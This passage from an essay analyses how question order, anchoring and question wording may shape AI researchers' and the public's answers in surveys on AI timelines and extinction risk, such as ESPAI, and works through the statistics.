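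The list could raise answers for "extremely bad" through assimilation or lower them through contrast. It could also convince respondents that AI will mostly do moderate harm. They would then assign more probability to "on balance bad", leaving less for the other outcomes, possibly including "extremely bad".

Grace and colleagues do not compare the two halves in their appendix of supplementary results, but they have made the anonymised answers public. The calculation is simple. In each half, we find the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least 10%, and subtract one share from the other. The overall share was 38%, and 2,704 people answered the question, so there were about 1,345 in one half and 1,359 in the other. If the list had no effect, the standard error of the difference would be

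$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{1345} + \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{1359}} \approx 0.019.$$

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3.7 percentage points. The test would probably detect a true difference of 5 points.

Comparing medians would be much less informative because answers cluster on round numbers. Both halves of the sample could have a median of 5% even if 45% of respondents in one half and only 31% in the other gave at least 10%.

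Among the researchers who rated the scenarios, the most concerned probably gave the highest probabilities. That wouldn't show that rating the scenarios changed their answers, because worried people would give high probabilities in any order. In the marriage experiment, everyone answered both questions, so the correlations in the two orders could be compared. In ESPAI, the other half of the researchers never rated the scenarios, so we can compare only the distributions of the two halves' probabilities.

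Three further checks would make the test stronger. The first is whether equal numbers of people in each half dropped out before the five-outcome question, since a list of dangers might put some of them off. The second is which questions the other half answered at that stage, because those could also have affected later answers. The third is whether the effect runs in the same direction among researchers who studied in different parts of the world. Almost two-fifths of the researchers whose HLMI forecasts Grace and colleagues sorted by region did their undergraduate degree in Asia. If some of them reacted like Haberstroh's Chinese students, opposite effects could cancel out in the full sample.

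The test could also show how long an effect lasts. The direct extinction question comes at the end of the survey, and AI Impacts assigned its variants independently of the earlier questions. About 660 people in each half should have received the general variant. With 47% of them answering at least 10%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 5.4 points between the halves. An effect that appeared in the five-outcome question but not in this one would have faded within minutes.

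Grace and colleagues did test the effect of naming one particular danger. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave everyone four examples of it. In 2023, a random half also saw a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. With 1,329 respondents, an effect larger than about 0.14 standard deviations is unlikely.

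That result is reassuring about small changes in wording, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of listing eleven dangers. Bias is a familiar problem, and one of the four examples that everyone saw already mentioned research on long-term existential risks. Under the averaging model, adding a fifth, mild example should make little difference. The answers were also about research priorities, and people may hold those opinions more firmly than their estimates of the probability of extinction.

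### Dietterich's objection

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the problem goes beyond any single list. AI Impacts invited him to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thinks they focus on how much people should worry instead of on careful risk analysis.

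Dietterich also objected that some questions tell respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The five-outcome question does this openly, so its answers are correct as long as readers remember the assumption. The direct extinction question makes no such assumption, but respondents reach it after answering others that do, and some may carry it over. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI is ever built, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, and no chance otherwise. Her answer to the direct question should be

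$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05,$$

or 5%. If she is still assuming that HLMI will exist, she writes 10%. Giving a random half of the sample the direct question at the start would show whether this happens.

Katja Grace has replied to criticism of this kind in two places. In one, she told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to ask about existential risk, but it doesn't show whether the surrounding questions influence the answers.

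In her other reply, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she doesn't name Dietterich but addresses a more specific worry that researchers who disapproved of the focus on existential risk stopped answering, which would leave the more worried ones in the sample. She points out that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks before extinction, and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page.

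The figures support Grace on this point. She considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the direct question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. Skipping can't have affected the five-outcome question, because respondents had to answer it to continue.

The 95% leaves out people who opened the survey and answered nothing. There were 492 of them in 2023, about 15% of everyone who opened it. AI Impacts thinks many of them left before extinction came up. We can test an even more extreme case by assuming that all 3,270 people who opened the survey should count, and that everyone who didn't answer the five-outcome question would have given "extremely bad" less than 5%. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 58% to

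$$\frac{0.58 \times 2704}{3270} \approx 48\%,$$

and the median would drop just below 5%. People close surveys for many reasons, so the real effect must be much smaller. Early departures are not a convincing explanation for the survey's results, though they could have contributed slightly.

But earlier questions can influence people who finish a survey. If a list of dangers led every respondent to double their answer, the completion rate could still be 95%. A high completion rate also means that more people were exposed to any influence the questions had.

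The order of the questions is more relevant to Dietterich's objection, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. The survey does not open with extinction. However, half of the researchers considered eleven dangers in a row before estimating how good or bad advanced AI would be, and Grace and colleagues report no matching list of benefits. The five-outcome question itself has as many good outcomes as bad ones. Comparing the answers of the two halves would partly show whether the earlier questions skewed them.

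### All tasks and all occupations

The gap between ESPAI's forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" may also be partly a question-order effect. It concerns dates and not catastrophe, but it is one of the largest unexplained differences in the survey, and it has appeared in three rounds:

| Survey | 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance of full automation of all occupations | Gap in years |
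|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The definitions differed, as did the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and so did the earlier questions. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for four named jobs. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations.

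The question about the last job seems especially likely to affect later answers. Full automation can't happen before the last occupation is automated, so anyone who has just written "80 years" for that job has to give at least 80 years for all occupations. Someone asked about all tasks might think of typical office work and never consider the hardest case.

Changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this explanation. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the 50% date moved about 32 years earlier for the last job and about 38 years earlier for all occupations, but only about 12 years earlier for all tasks. These are differences between trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The first two are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly 5 to 59 years and 13 to 62 years. We would expect the dates for the last job and for all occupations to move together whatever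 the question order, because the two events are nearly the same. The result therefore suggests that people think about all occupations by thinking about the hardest job, but it doesn't suggest that the earlier question made them do so.

Researchers could test this by asking a randomly chosen group about all tasks after the same questions on single occupations, without changing the definition or the instruction about science. If the 50% date moved from 2047 towards 2116, the earlier questions would explain at least part of the gap. If it stayed near 2047, the definition or the instruction would be the better explanation.

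An effect of this kind might not be a bias, because a person who considers the hardest job before answering may give a more careful forecast than one who doesn't. The same problem would arise with questions about catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in ESPAI and regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the survey doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Researchers could address this by first asking people to describe the most likely route. People might then give higher probabilities because the danger has become vivid, or lower ones because they can't think of a convincing route. Either change could be an improvement, and we can't tell from the forecasts about automation which to expect.

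### Benefits and harms in public polls

Polls of the public more often measure general attitudes to AI than a probability of catastrophe, and their results can differ widely on similar questions. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 estimated that 9% of American adults expected AI to do more good than harm, 46% expected equal amounts and 41% expected more harm. In April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans a similar question and estimated that 48% expected more good, 19% expected equal amounts and 31% expected more harm.

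Rethink Priorities could not say what caused the difference. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something threatening. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from and used a different sample.

The earlier questions could also have contributed, though probably not through simple assimilation. Rethink Priorities lists the question on good and harm last, after those on pausing AI research, worrying about AI and human extinction. If respondents answered in that order, they had already thought about several dangers, yet they were much more favourable than Monmouth's respondents. Contrast would fit better, because people who had already reported their fears might have set them aside. But two separate polls can't show this, because any other difference between them could also explain the result.

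The same poll asked about extinction directly, with verbal answers such as "slightly likely" and "moderately likely". An estimated 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. An experiment that varied the order of questions could show whether more people choose "moderately likely" after reading about dangers. But it could miss a rise in their estimates from 2% to 5%, since people might call both "slightly likely".

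An American survey of 2,000 people could provide a better test. According to the questionnaire in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, respondents first rated five global risks selected at random from a list of fifteen. The five included harm from AI for 573 respondents, who gave its likelihood over the next 10 years in ranges such as "5–20%". The harm in question was widespread damage to people, the economy and the environment, which is far broader than extinction. All respondents later said whether they supported or opposed the development of AI, and 41% supported it while 22% opposed it.

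We could compare support among the 573 people who had rated AI's harms with support among the other 1,427. Chance alone could make the two percentages differ by up to about 5 points. We would first need to check the random selection, because about 667 people should have rated each risk if all had the same chance of selection, but 1,073 rated food crises.

The survey also varied the benefits people read about. Just before the question on support, everyone saw five uses of AI picked at random from a list of fourteen. Two of the fourteen were medical: diagnosing diseases such as skin cancer, and predicting who is at risk of various diseases. If every use was equally likely to appear, the chance of seeing at least one of these was

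$$1 - \frac{\binom{12}{5}}{\binom{14}{5}} = 1 - \frac{792}{2002} \approx 60\%.$$

About 1,200 people should therefore have read about a medical use, and about 800 should not have. Combining this with the first random selection divides people into four groups, depending on whether they had considered AI's harms, its medical uses, both or neither. If medical uses influenced the overall judgment, support should be higher among those who read about them. The effect might be small, because everyone saw five uses and reading a list takes less thought than answering a question.

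The test would measure support for AI, not the perceived chance of catastrophe, and earlier questions may affect the two differently. In the German survey on government spending, anchors changed people's estimates much more than their opinions on what the government should spend. A similar survey could measure both by asking people to enter a probability of extinction after the question on support.

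## Does a person's earlier answer hold the next one in place?

A respondent's earlier answer can influence her later ones. Suppose an AI researcher types 5% next to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and several pages later is asked for the probability of extinction. She may type 5% again because she still believes it, because she starts from her first figure and adjusts too little, or because she wants her two answers to agree. The answer is the same in all three cases, but the second 5% confirms the first only if she worked it out afresh.

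### Starting points and consistency

People adjust too little from starting values they come up with themselves, according to *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. An earlier survey answer differs slightly, because respondents produce it only because researchers ask them to. The difference may not matter much, since Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson argue that the distinction between people's own anchors and those an experimenter provides is not fundamental.

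The effect of a starting point is easier to see when people don't feel bound by it. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, showed people a stranger's estimates of quantities such as the area of Singapore and told them they were free to ignore these. Each person then gave a low and a high value for every quantity. For unfamiliar quantities, the midpoints of these ranges had a correlation of 0.40 with the stranger's estimates, but only 0.02 with estimates they had not seen. A wish for consistency can't explain the higher correlation, because nobody needs to be consistent with a stranger. Some people may have taken the stranger's figure as a hint, though, which is less likely with their own answer from a few minutes ago.

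It seems hard to move people away from their starting points by warning them about anchoring. In a 2005 experiment with 48 participants, Epley and Gilovich found that people adjusted further from their own anchors after such a warning. But Norris (2019) describes a replication attempt, with samples of 207, 195 and 197 people, that found no consistent effect.

The best evidence that people want their answers to be consistent comes from Falk and Zimmermann (2013), *A Taste for Consistency and Survey Response Behavior*. In three surveys, adding a question changed the answers to later, related questions. One subtle manipulation reduced the share of people who agreed that a murderer should stay in prison for life by more than 20 percentage points. Respondents were giving an opinion, not an estimate, so the effect on a probability could be smaller.

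People might want to be consistent because it makes a good impression. In an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann (2011), participants correctly expected other people to value consistent behaviour. That motive should be weak in an anonymous online survey. But *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) found signs of an internal wish for consistency, which could operate without an audience. People who had to write down an estimate before receiving more information formed substantially less accurate beliefs, because they neglected information that challenged their first opinion.

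### Two answers from the same researcher

Each ESPAI respondent reaches the direct extinction question only minutes after the five-outcome question, so neither answer is an independent check on the other. AI Impacts nevertheless describes the five-outcome question as "another check" on respondents' views about extinction, and Grace and colleagues treat the similarity between the two sets of answers as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk.

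The survey's main finding doesn't depend on the second answer, so repetition can't explain it. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5% before anyone had asked them for a probability of extinction.

It could weaken two other conclusions. The answers to the two questions are close, so Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or permanent disempowerment. If respondents simply repeated a number, we can infer little about what they imagined from how close the answers are.

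The other conclusion is that the exact wording of the direct question makes little difference. But the three groups that received its variants had all already answered the same five-outcome question. If respondents give their first figure half the weight in their second answer, a change in wording that would otherwise raise the average by 6 points would raise it by only 3. The variants would then look more alike than if each group had seen the direct question first.

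Not all respondents copied their first figure. In 2023, 38% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, while 47% of those who received the general variant of the direct question answered it with at least 10%. At least about 9% must therefore have moved from below 10% to 10% or higher. This is surprising because the direct question covers fewer outcomes, so a researcher who made her two answers consistent would usually have given it a lower figure.

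A partial pull is still possible. In the earlier model of an anchored estimate, we can treat a respondent's first answer as the anchor, and the answer she would give to the direct question if it came first as $m$. The 2023 means were 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general variant. If everyone gives the first answer the same weight $w$, the average of $m$ is

$$\bar{m} = \frac{16.2 - 9w}{1 - w}.$$

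This gives 16.2% if the first answer has no influence, 18% if its weight is 0.2 and 23.4% if its weight is 0.5. If respondents stay too close to their first figure, the earlier question makes their two answers agree more closely than they otherwise would and lowers the published mean for the direct question.

AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group only the direct question. A mean near 16% would suggest that the first answer has little influence on the average, while a mean near 23% would suggest a strong influence. But leaving out the five-outcome question also removes its list of good and bad outcomes, which could itself affect the answer. A second group could rank the five outcomes by likelihood, without giving numbers, before answering the direct question. If its answers to that question matched the first group's, the list would not be the cause of the difference.

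An earlier answer could affect the next one by serving as a starting point or by making people want to be consistent. Separating these effects would take one more group, whose members could see another researcher's five percentages instead of entering their own. If their answers moved towards those percentages, a wish to be consistent with their own earlier answers couldn't be the reason. Counting how many researchers gave the same figure twice would be less useful, because researchers might repeat 5% out of habit or because they firmly believe it.

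### Before and after one argument

In the main round of its poll of the American public, AI Impacts found that 65% of people gave the same probability before and after reading an argument, while 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Many of the 65% may have repeated their first answer out of habit or to be consistent, but others may have found the argument unconvincing.

People changed their answers much more, in both directions, when they used a slider. AI Impacts' explanation is that it is hard to hit the same number again if you don't remember it. Someone who types "20" into a box can easily remember it and type it again. Someone using a slider can stop at a point that looks right without thinking of a number. If she lands on 23% the first time and 26% the second, the poll records a rise even though her opinion is the same.

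A slider may therefore weaken the hold of the first answer, but it also adds random movement. Comparing the average change for sliders and boxes could help to tell these effects apart. Random movements up and down should roughly cancel out, leaving the average change about the same for both. If people with a box were persuaded but stuck to their old number, the average rise should be larger with a slider. Anyone could make this comparison with the poll's public data, although the groups may be too small for a clear answer.

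People changed their answer about as often with buttons as with a text box, which surprised AI Impacts because some buttons covered ranges as wide as 5–25%. A person can move from 8% to 20% and still press the same button. Similar rates of recorded change could therefore mean that more people changed their minds with buttons than with a text box.

We can conclude little from a change of answer, as the control argument about music production shows. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was third worst at raising people's estimates but third best in ratings of how compelling it was, and overall its results looked much like those of the real arguments. Some of the movement after any argument must therefore come from answering twice or from misunderstanding, not from persuasion. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling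 it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

People changed their first answers more often when the argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people who saw both, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it, so 70% changed their answer, compared with 35% in the main round, which had no counterarguments. The sample is small and the rounds may have differed in other ways, but people do not seem firmly anchored to their first answer when they read reasons to lower it.

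### Before and after an hour at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 also answered twice. Between the two surveys, they heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presenting the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The talk was followed by a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments and 13 minutes of audience questions. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched the answers of the 89 who completed both surveys.

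If each answer is treated as the midpoint of its range, the median rose from 50% to 70%, because the middle answer moved up one range and the ranges near the middle are 20 points wide. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of the audience chose the same range both times. Another 33% chose a higher range and 7% a lower one.

People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their answers. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

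| Prior familiarity | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits the idea that people with vague views are easier to influence. But people who knew the subject well had probably already heard many of the arguments, so they also had less reason to change their answers. The expert group is too small to show much, since only two of its members changed theirs.

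The 61% doesn't reliably measure how much the first answer influenced the second. Someone who moved from 42% to 58% stayed in the same range, so some people changed their minds without changing their answer. The ranges also had labels, such as "roughly a coin flip", that are easy to remember an hour later, so people could repeat their choice without estimating again.

A bigger problem is that everyone in the matched sample had answered beforehand. Let $T$ be the average change the event would cause in people who had not given an earlier answer, and $w$ the weight that a first answer has in the second. The change we observe is

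$$s = (1 - w)T.$$

The observed change was 6.4 points. The event alone could have changed answers by 6.4 points, with no effect from the first answer, or by 12.8 points, with the first answer holding back half of the change. The survey measures $s$, but we also need $T$ to work out $w$.

A random group that answered only after the event would make it possible to estimate the weight people gave their earlier answers. If this group's mean was 63.3%, which is 12.8 points above the mean before the event, the weight would be 0.5. If its mean was 56.9%, the weight would be 0. The comparison would work even if people felt social pressure to report a higher risk after the talk, a possibility raised in the paper, because that pressure should affect both groups in the same way.

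Another 24 people answered only the second survey, but they weren't randomly assigned to it, and the paper leaves them out of its main analysis. Some may have arrived late, and others may have responded because the event impressed them. Even a random group of 24 would be too small, because if individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone could shift the group's average by about 10 points either way.

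Falk and Zimmermann (2018) found that people who write down an estimate first pay less attention to what they hear afterwards. This suggests that $T$ is larger than $s$, meaning the event would have moved the audience further if nobody had asked for an estimate at the start. Their participants did a different task, however, so we can't use their result to work out how much further.

### A best guess before the extremes

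The same question arises when someone gives a best guess and a range around it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people state ranges that are too narrow partly because they start from a best guess and adjust too little in each direction. Block and Harper quote a 1974 example in which someone estimates how many foreign cars the United States imported in 1968. He reasons his way to 900,000, then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand to get a range of roughly 600,000 to 1,200,000, although he is supposed to be 98% sure that the range contains the true number.

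If this is right, writing down a best guess first should narrow the range, or at least not widen it. Block and Harper tested this in several experiments. Some people gave only a low and a high value, some first wrote down their own best guess, and some first saw a stranger's. For unfamiliar quantities, the table gives the share of ranges that contained the true value, with the typical ratio of high to low value in brackets. For the last experiment, the table includes only people who did not also rate their own ability.

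| Experiment | Range people aimed for | No guess first | Own guess first | Stranger's guess first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34.6% (3.3) | 46.1% (3.9) | – |
| 3 | 50% | – | 41.7% (4.2) | 26.8% (2.6) |
| 4 | 50% | 35.0% (4.0) | 46.7% (4.3) | 32.9% (2.8) |
| 5 | 90% | 34.5% (3.9) | 43.8% (5.6) | – |
| 6 | 90% | 34.8% (3.5) | 45.2% (4.2) | 30.8% (3.3) |

People were overconfident in every group, and in the last two experiments, ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time contained it less than half the time. But those who wrote down their own guess first did better and gave wider ranges, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the experiments with 50% ranges, the difference in width was too small to rule out chance.

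The results for a stranger's guess give the theory some support. In the fourth experiment, people who saw a stranger's guess gave narrower ranges than people with no guess, but the difference was not clear in the sixth. Seeing a number can therefore narrow a range, but the effect seems to depend on who produced the number.

In the fifth experiment, Block and Harper asked another group to make a best guess and keep it in mind without writing it down. The group's ranges contained the truth 35.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the ranges of people given no such instruction. This could be because people make a silent guess anyway, as Tversky and Kahneman supposed. Only writing the guess down made a difference. Block and Harper suspected that doing so makes people notice how little they know, and ratings from the sixth experiment are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 10, people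 rated their ability to estimate the quantities at 3.5 after writing their own guess, 4.3 with no guess and 5.1 after seeing a stranger's guess.

People still seem to build their ranges around the first figure. For unfamiliar quantities, the low value was typically about half the best guess and the high value about double it. An AI researcher who did the same with a 5% chance of extinction would give a range from 2.5% to 10%. A colleague who started from 20% would give 10% to 40%, so the two ranges would meet only at 10%. Asking for the extremes first might produce more overlap, but Block and Harper studied quantities with known values, not probabilities. With extinction, we could measure whether question order makes ranges wider, but not whether the wider ranges contain the truth more often.

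## Are AI researchers less easily moved than the public?

Estate agents value houses for a living, but an asking price can still pull their valuations. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed this in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), the source of the house experiment that Strack and Mussweiler cite. They let agents and business students in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and gave them a packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the listing price, which ran from $65,900 to $83,900. Agents who saw the lowest price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at $75,190. An anchoring index based on these averages is

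$$A = \frac{75{,}190 - 67{,}811}{83{,}900 - 65{,}900} = 0.41.$$

The students' index was 0.48, so the agents did only slightly better. They were also less willing than the students to admit using the listing price.

Only a handful of agents saw each listing price, but the result was similar for a second, more expensive house. The agents' average valuation of this house rose from $114,204 to $128,754 as the listing price rose from $119,900 to $149,900, an anchoring index of 0.49. The students' valuations moved further, so experience may have given the agents some protection.

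A listing price usually carries some information about a house, so an agent can reasonably take it into account. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested an anchor that had no bearing on the case. They gave German legal professionals the file of a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to total 3 or 9. The participants judged whether the right sentence was more or less than that many months on probation, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled 3 chose 5.3 months on average and those who rolled 9 chose 7.8, an anchoring index of 0.42.

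In another of their experiments, judges and prosecutors imagined a journalist phoning to ask whether the sentence in a rape case would be above or below either one year or three years. Those asked about one year gave an average sentence of about 25 months, and those asked about three years gave about 33 months. AI researchers also get calls from journalists, and a reporter who asks whether the chance of catastrophe is "more than 10%" gives them an anchor in the same way.

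### What experience can teach

Experience should protect people from anchors if it gives them a precise idea of the answer. Someone who has sold forty similar houses on one street knows that $84,000 is too much, regardless of the figure in the packet. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the subject has learnable regularities and the expert has had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback.

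Judges rarely get that feedback. A judge may learn that a higher court reduced a sentence, but nobody can tell her exactly how long the right sentence was. Estate agents do learn what houses sell for, but the asking price affects the sale price. An agent who values every house close to its listing price will often be roughly right, so he has little reason to change his method.

AI researchers get excellent feedback on some predictions. If they predict that a change to a model will improve its test scores, they may find out by the next morning whether they were right. They get slower feedback on forecasts of AI progress and none on forecasts of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that seniority had little effect on the probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes.

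*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Someone who can design a neural network but has never considered how an AI system might resist being shut down is more like a judge whose sentence is swayed by a dice roll than a weather forecaster with practice at estimating probabilities.

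### Given years or given probabilities

The largest randomised effect in ESPAI was on the forecast date of HLMI. The 50% point was 34 years away for researchers asked to give probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away for those asked to give years for fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues used both forms for every milestone, and each person had the same form throughout. The fixed years were usually 10, 20 and 50 from now, but the HLMI question had 40 instead of 50, apparently by mistake.

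The two forms of the question give dates of 2057 and 2040, counting from 2023. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting them equally, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know which form is more accurate.

The 17-year gap between the two forms is larger than the change in the combined forecast for HLMI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That forecast fell by 13 years, from 37 to 24, over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Fixed years also led to later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so the effect isn't limited to one sample.

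The printed years could have influenced respondents in two simple ways, but both would pull the answer towards 20 years, so neither can explain a rise from 17 to 34. Respondents who took the middle year as typical, as Schwarz and Hippler's television viewers seem to have done with the middle of a scale, would give HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. So would respondents who spread their probability evenly over the four periods that the three years create (the next 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, and later or never), because each period would get 25%.

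The order in which people work through the question may matter more. Suppose a researcher has only a vague view, and would find any forecast between these two plausible:

| Years from now | Earliest plausible forecast | Latest plausible forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 5% |
| 17 | 50% | 11% |
| 20 | 57% | 15% |
| 34 | 78% | 50% |
| 40 | 84% | 65% |

If we ask her when the chance will reach 50%, she may start from today and move forward until a year seems acceptable, stopping at 17 years. If we give her the years instead, she may start from 0% for each one and move up until the probability seems acceptable. She then writes 5%, 15% and 65%, which puts the 50% date 34 years away. In both cases she stops too soon, which makes the date early when she is choosing a year and late when she is choosing a probability.

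This applies Epley and Gilovich's account of adjustment to two dimensions, and I chose the figures in the table to match the result. Some older answers look as though people worked out each date from the one before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median waits for full automation of labour from the 2016 round as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 for a 50% chance and 200 for a 90% chance. Each wait is twice the one before, which could also come from a liking for round numbers. Asking for the 90% date first would be a better test, because people would then work back from it to the 50% date and should put that date later. Röseler and colleagues' experiments with time pressure also cast some doubt on the theory itself.

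### Explanations without an anchor

Some researchers may think that HLMI will never arrive. They can express this belief when asked for probabilities, by leaving some of the 100% unused, but not when they have to name the year when the chance reaches 90%. In that case, they may answer as if the question were "supposing it happens, when?"

Take a researcher who thinks there is a two-thirds chance that HLMI ever arrives. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will take no more than 17 years and a 75% chance that it will take no more than 34. Given fixed probabilities, she ignores the possibility of "never" and writes 17 years next to 50%. Given fixed years, she takes it into account, and her probability for 34 years is

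$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Her 50% date is 17 years away on one form and 34 on the other, the same gap as in the survey, even though no number has influenced her. We don't know that researchers give "never" as much as a third of their probability. But this explanation doesn't depend on anchoring, and one extra question ("What is the chance that this never happens?") could test it.

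Another possible cause is how Grace and colleagues turn answers into dates. Each person's three answers don't give a complete forecast, so the researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them and then average the curves. The choice of curve can greatly affect the date assigned to an individual. For example, one respondent might give HLMI an 11% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 36% within 40, while another gives 11%, 20% and 33%. The first set of answers lies on a gamma curve that reaches 50% after about 62 years. The second could come from someone who sees a 40% chance that HLMI never comes, and whose probability would reach 50% only after about 88 years. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent this person's view and will usually give too early a date.

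This explains little of the gap, though. If Grace and colleagues calculated the 34 years in the same way as the overall forecast, it is the point where the average of everyone's curves reaches 50%. That point lies between 20 and 40 years, and respondents gave probabilities for both. As long as the curves pass close to those answers, another type of curve could move the point to 30 or 38 years, but not to 17, because the average probability for 20 years was below 50%. Curve fitting could still distort the result if many curves fit badly. AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse these forecasts.

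Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. Elsewhere in the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing improvement or other input. Grace and colleagues received far more answers of 0% or 100% than they expected and took this as a possible sign of confusion. In the question about dates, a hurried reader might give the chance that HLMI arrives around a certain year instead of by that year, which would lower the probabilities and make the forecast later.

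One estimate in the survey used neither form. Researchers said how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. If someone has seen a quarter of the progress in five years, the rest will take at most another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. That is much closer to 17 years than to 34, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because each projection covers a single area of AI and human-level performance at every task depends on the slowest area.

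Whatever the cause, AI researchers' answer to a question about AI doubled when the form of the question changed. We can't say whether the public's answer would have changed more, because Grace and colleagues did not put both forms to a public sample. We also can't infer this from the 600,000-fold drop in the XPT's public survey, because that drop concerned a different question and followed several changes at once.

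### Three ways of asking about extinction

The three variants of the direct extinction question went to random groups of researchers in 2023, with these results:

| Variant | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in the detailed results they describe it as the share who gave a "greater than 10%" chance. "At least" must be right, because the loss-of-control group's median is exactly 10%, and it would be higher if 51% of the group had answered above 10%. The difference matters because many respondents answered exactly 10%.

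The loss-of-control variant has twice the median of the general one, and this looks like a strong effect of wording. The shares tell us more. If both groups came from the same population, the standard error of the difference between 47% and 51% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1321} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{661}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in eleven. In the preprint, the higher share is 51.4%, so the true gap could be almost 5 points, which would be borderline. Either way, it is poor evidence that naming loss of control makes researchers more worried.

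The 100-year limit had a clearer effect:

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and general | 4 points | 2.4 points | 1.7 |
| General and within 100 years | 6 points | 2.4 points | 2.5 |
| Loss of control and within 100 years | 10 points | 2.7 points | 3.7 |

Fewer researchers gave the narrower event a chance of at least 10%, as consistency requires. The difference was small, which suggests that most of those who fear a catastrophe expect it within a century, if it comes at all. The result also shows that groups of this size can reveal fairly modest differences. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general variant and 162 the one about loss of control, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily have been due to chance.

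None of this measures anchoring, because the "100" in the question is part of the event.

### The 2024 answers

The results of the next round appeared in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Press accounts give separate figures for only one of the three variants:

| Variant in 2024 | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3% | 10% | – |
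| All three combined (1,489 answers) | 18.2% | 10% | 51% |

The combined median is from a Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The other figures are from Portfolio, which also reports that 26% of the researchers gave at least a 25% chance.

We can work out roughly what the other two variants had in common. If half of the respondents got the general variant, as in 2023, the others must have had an average of about

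$$2 \times 18.2 - 18.3 = 18.1\%.$$

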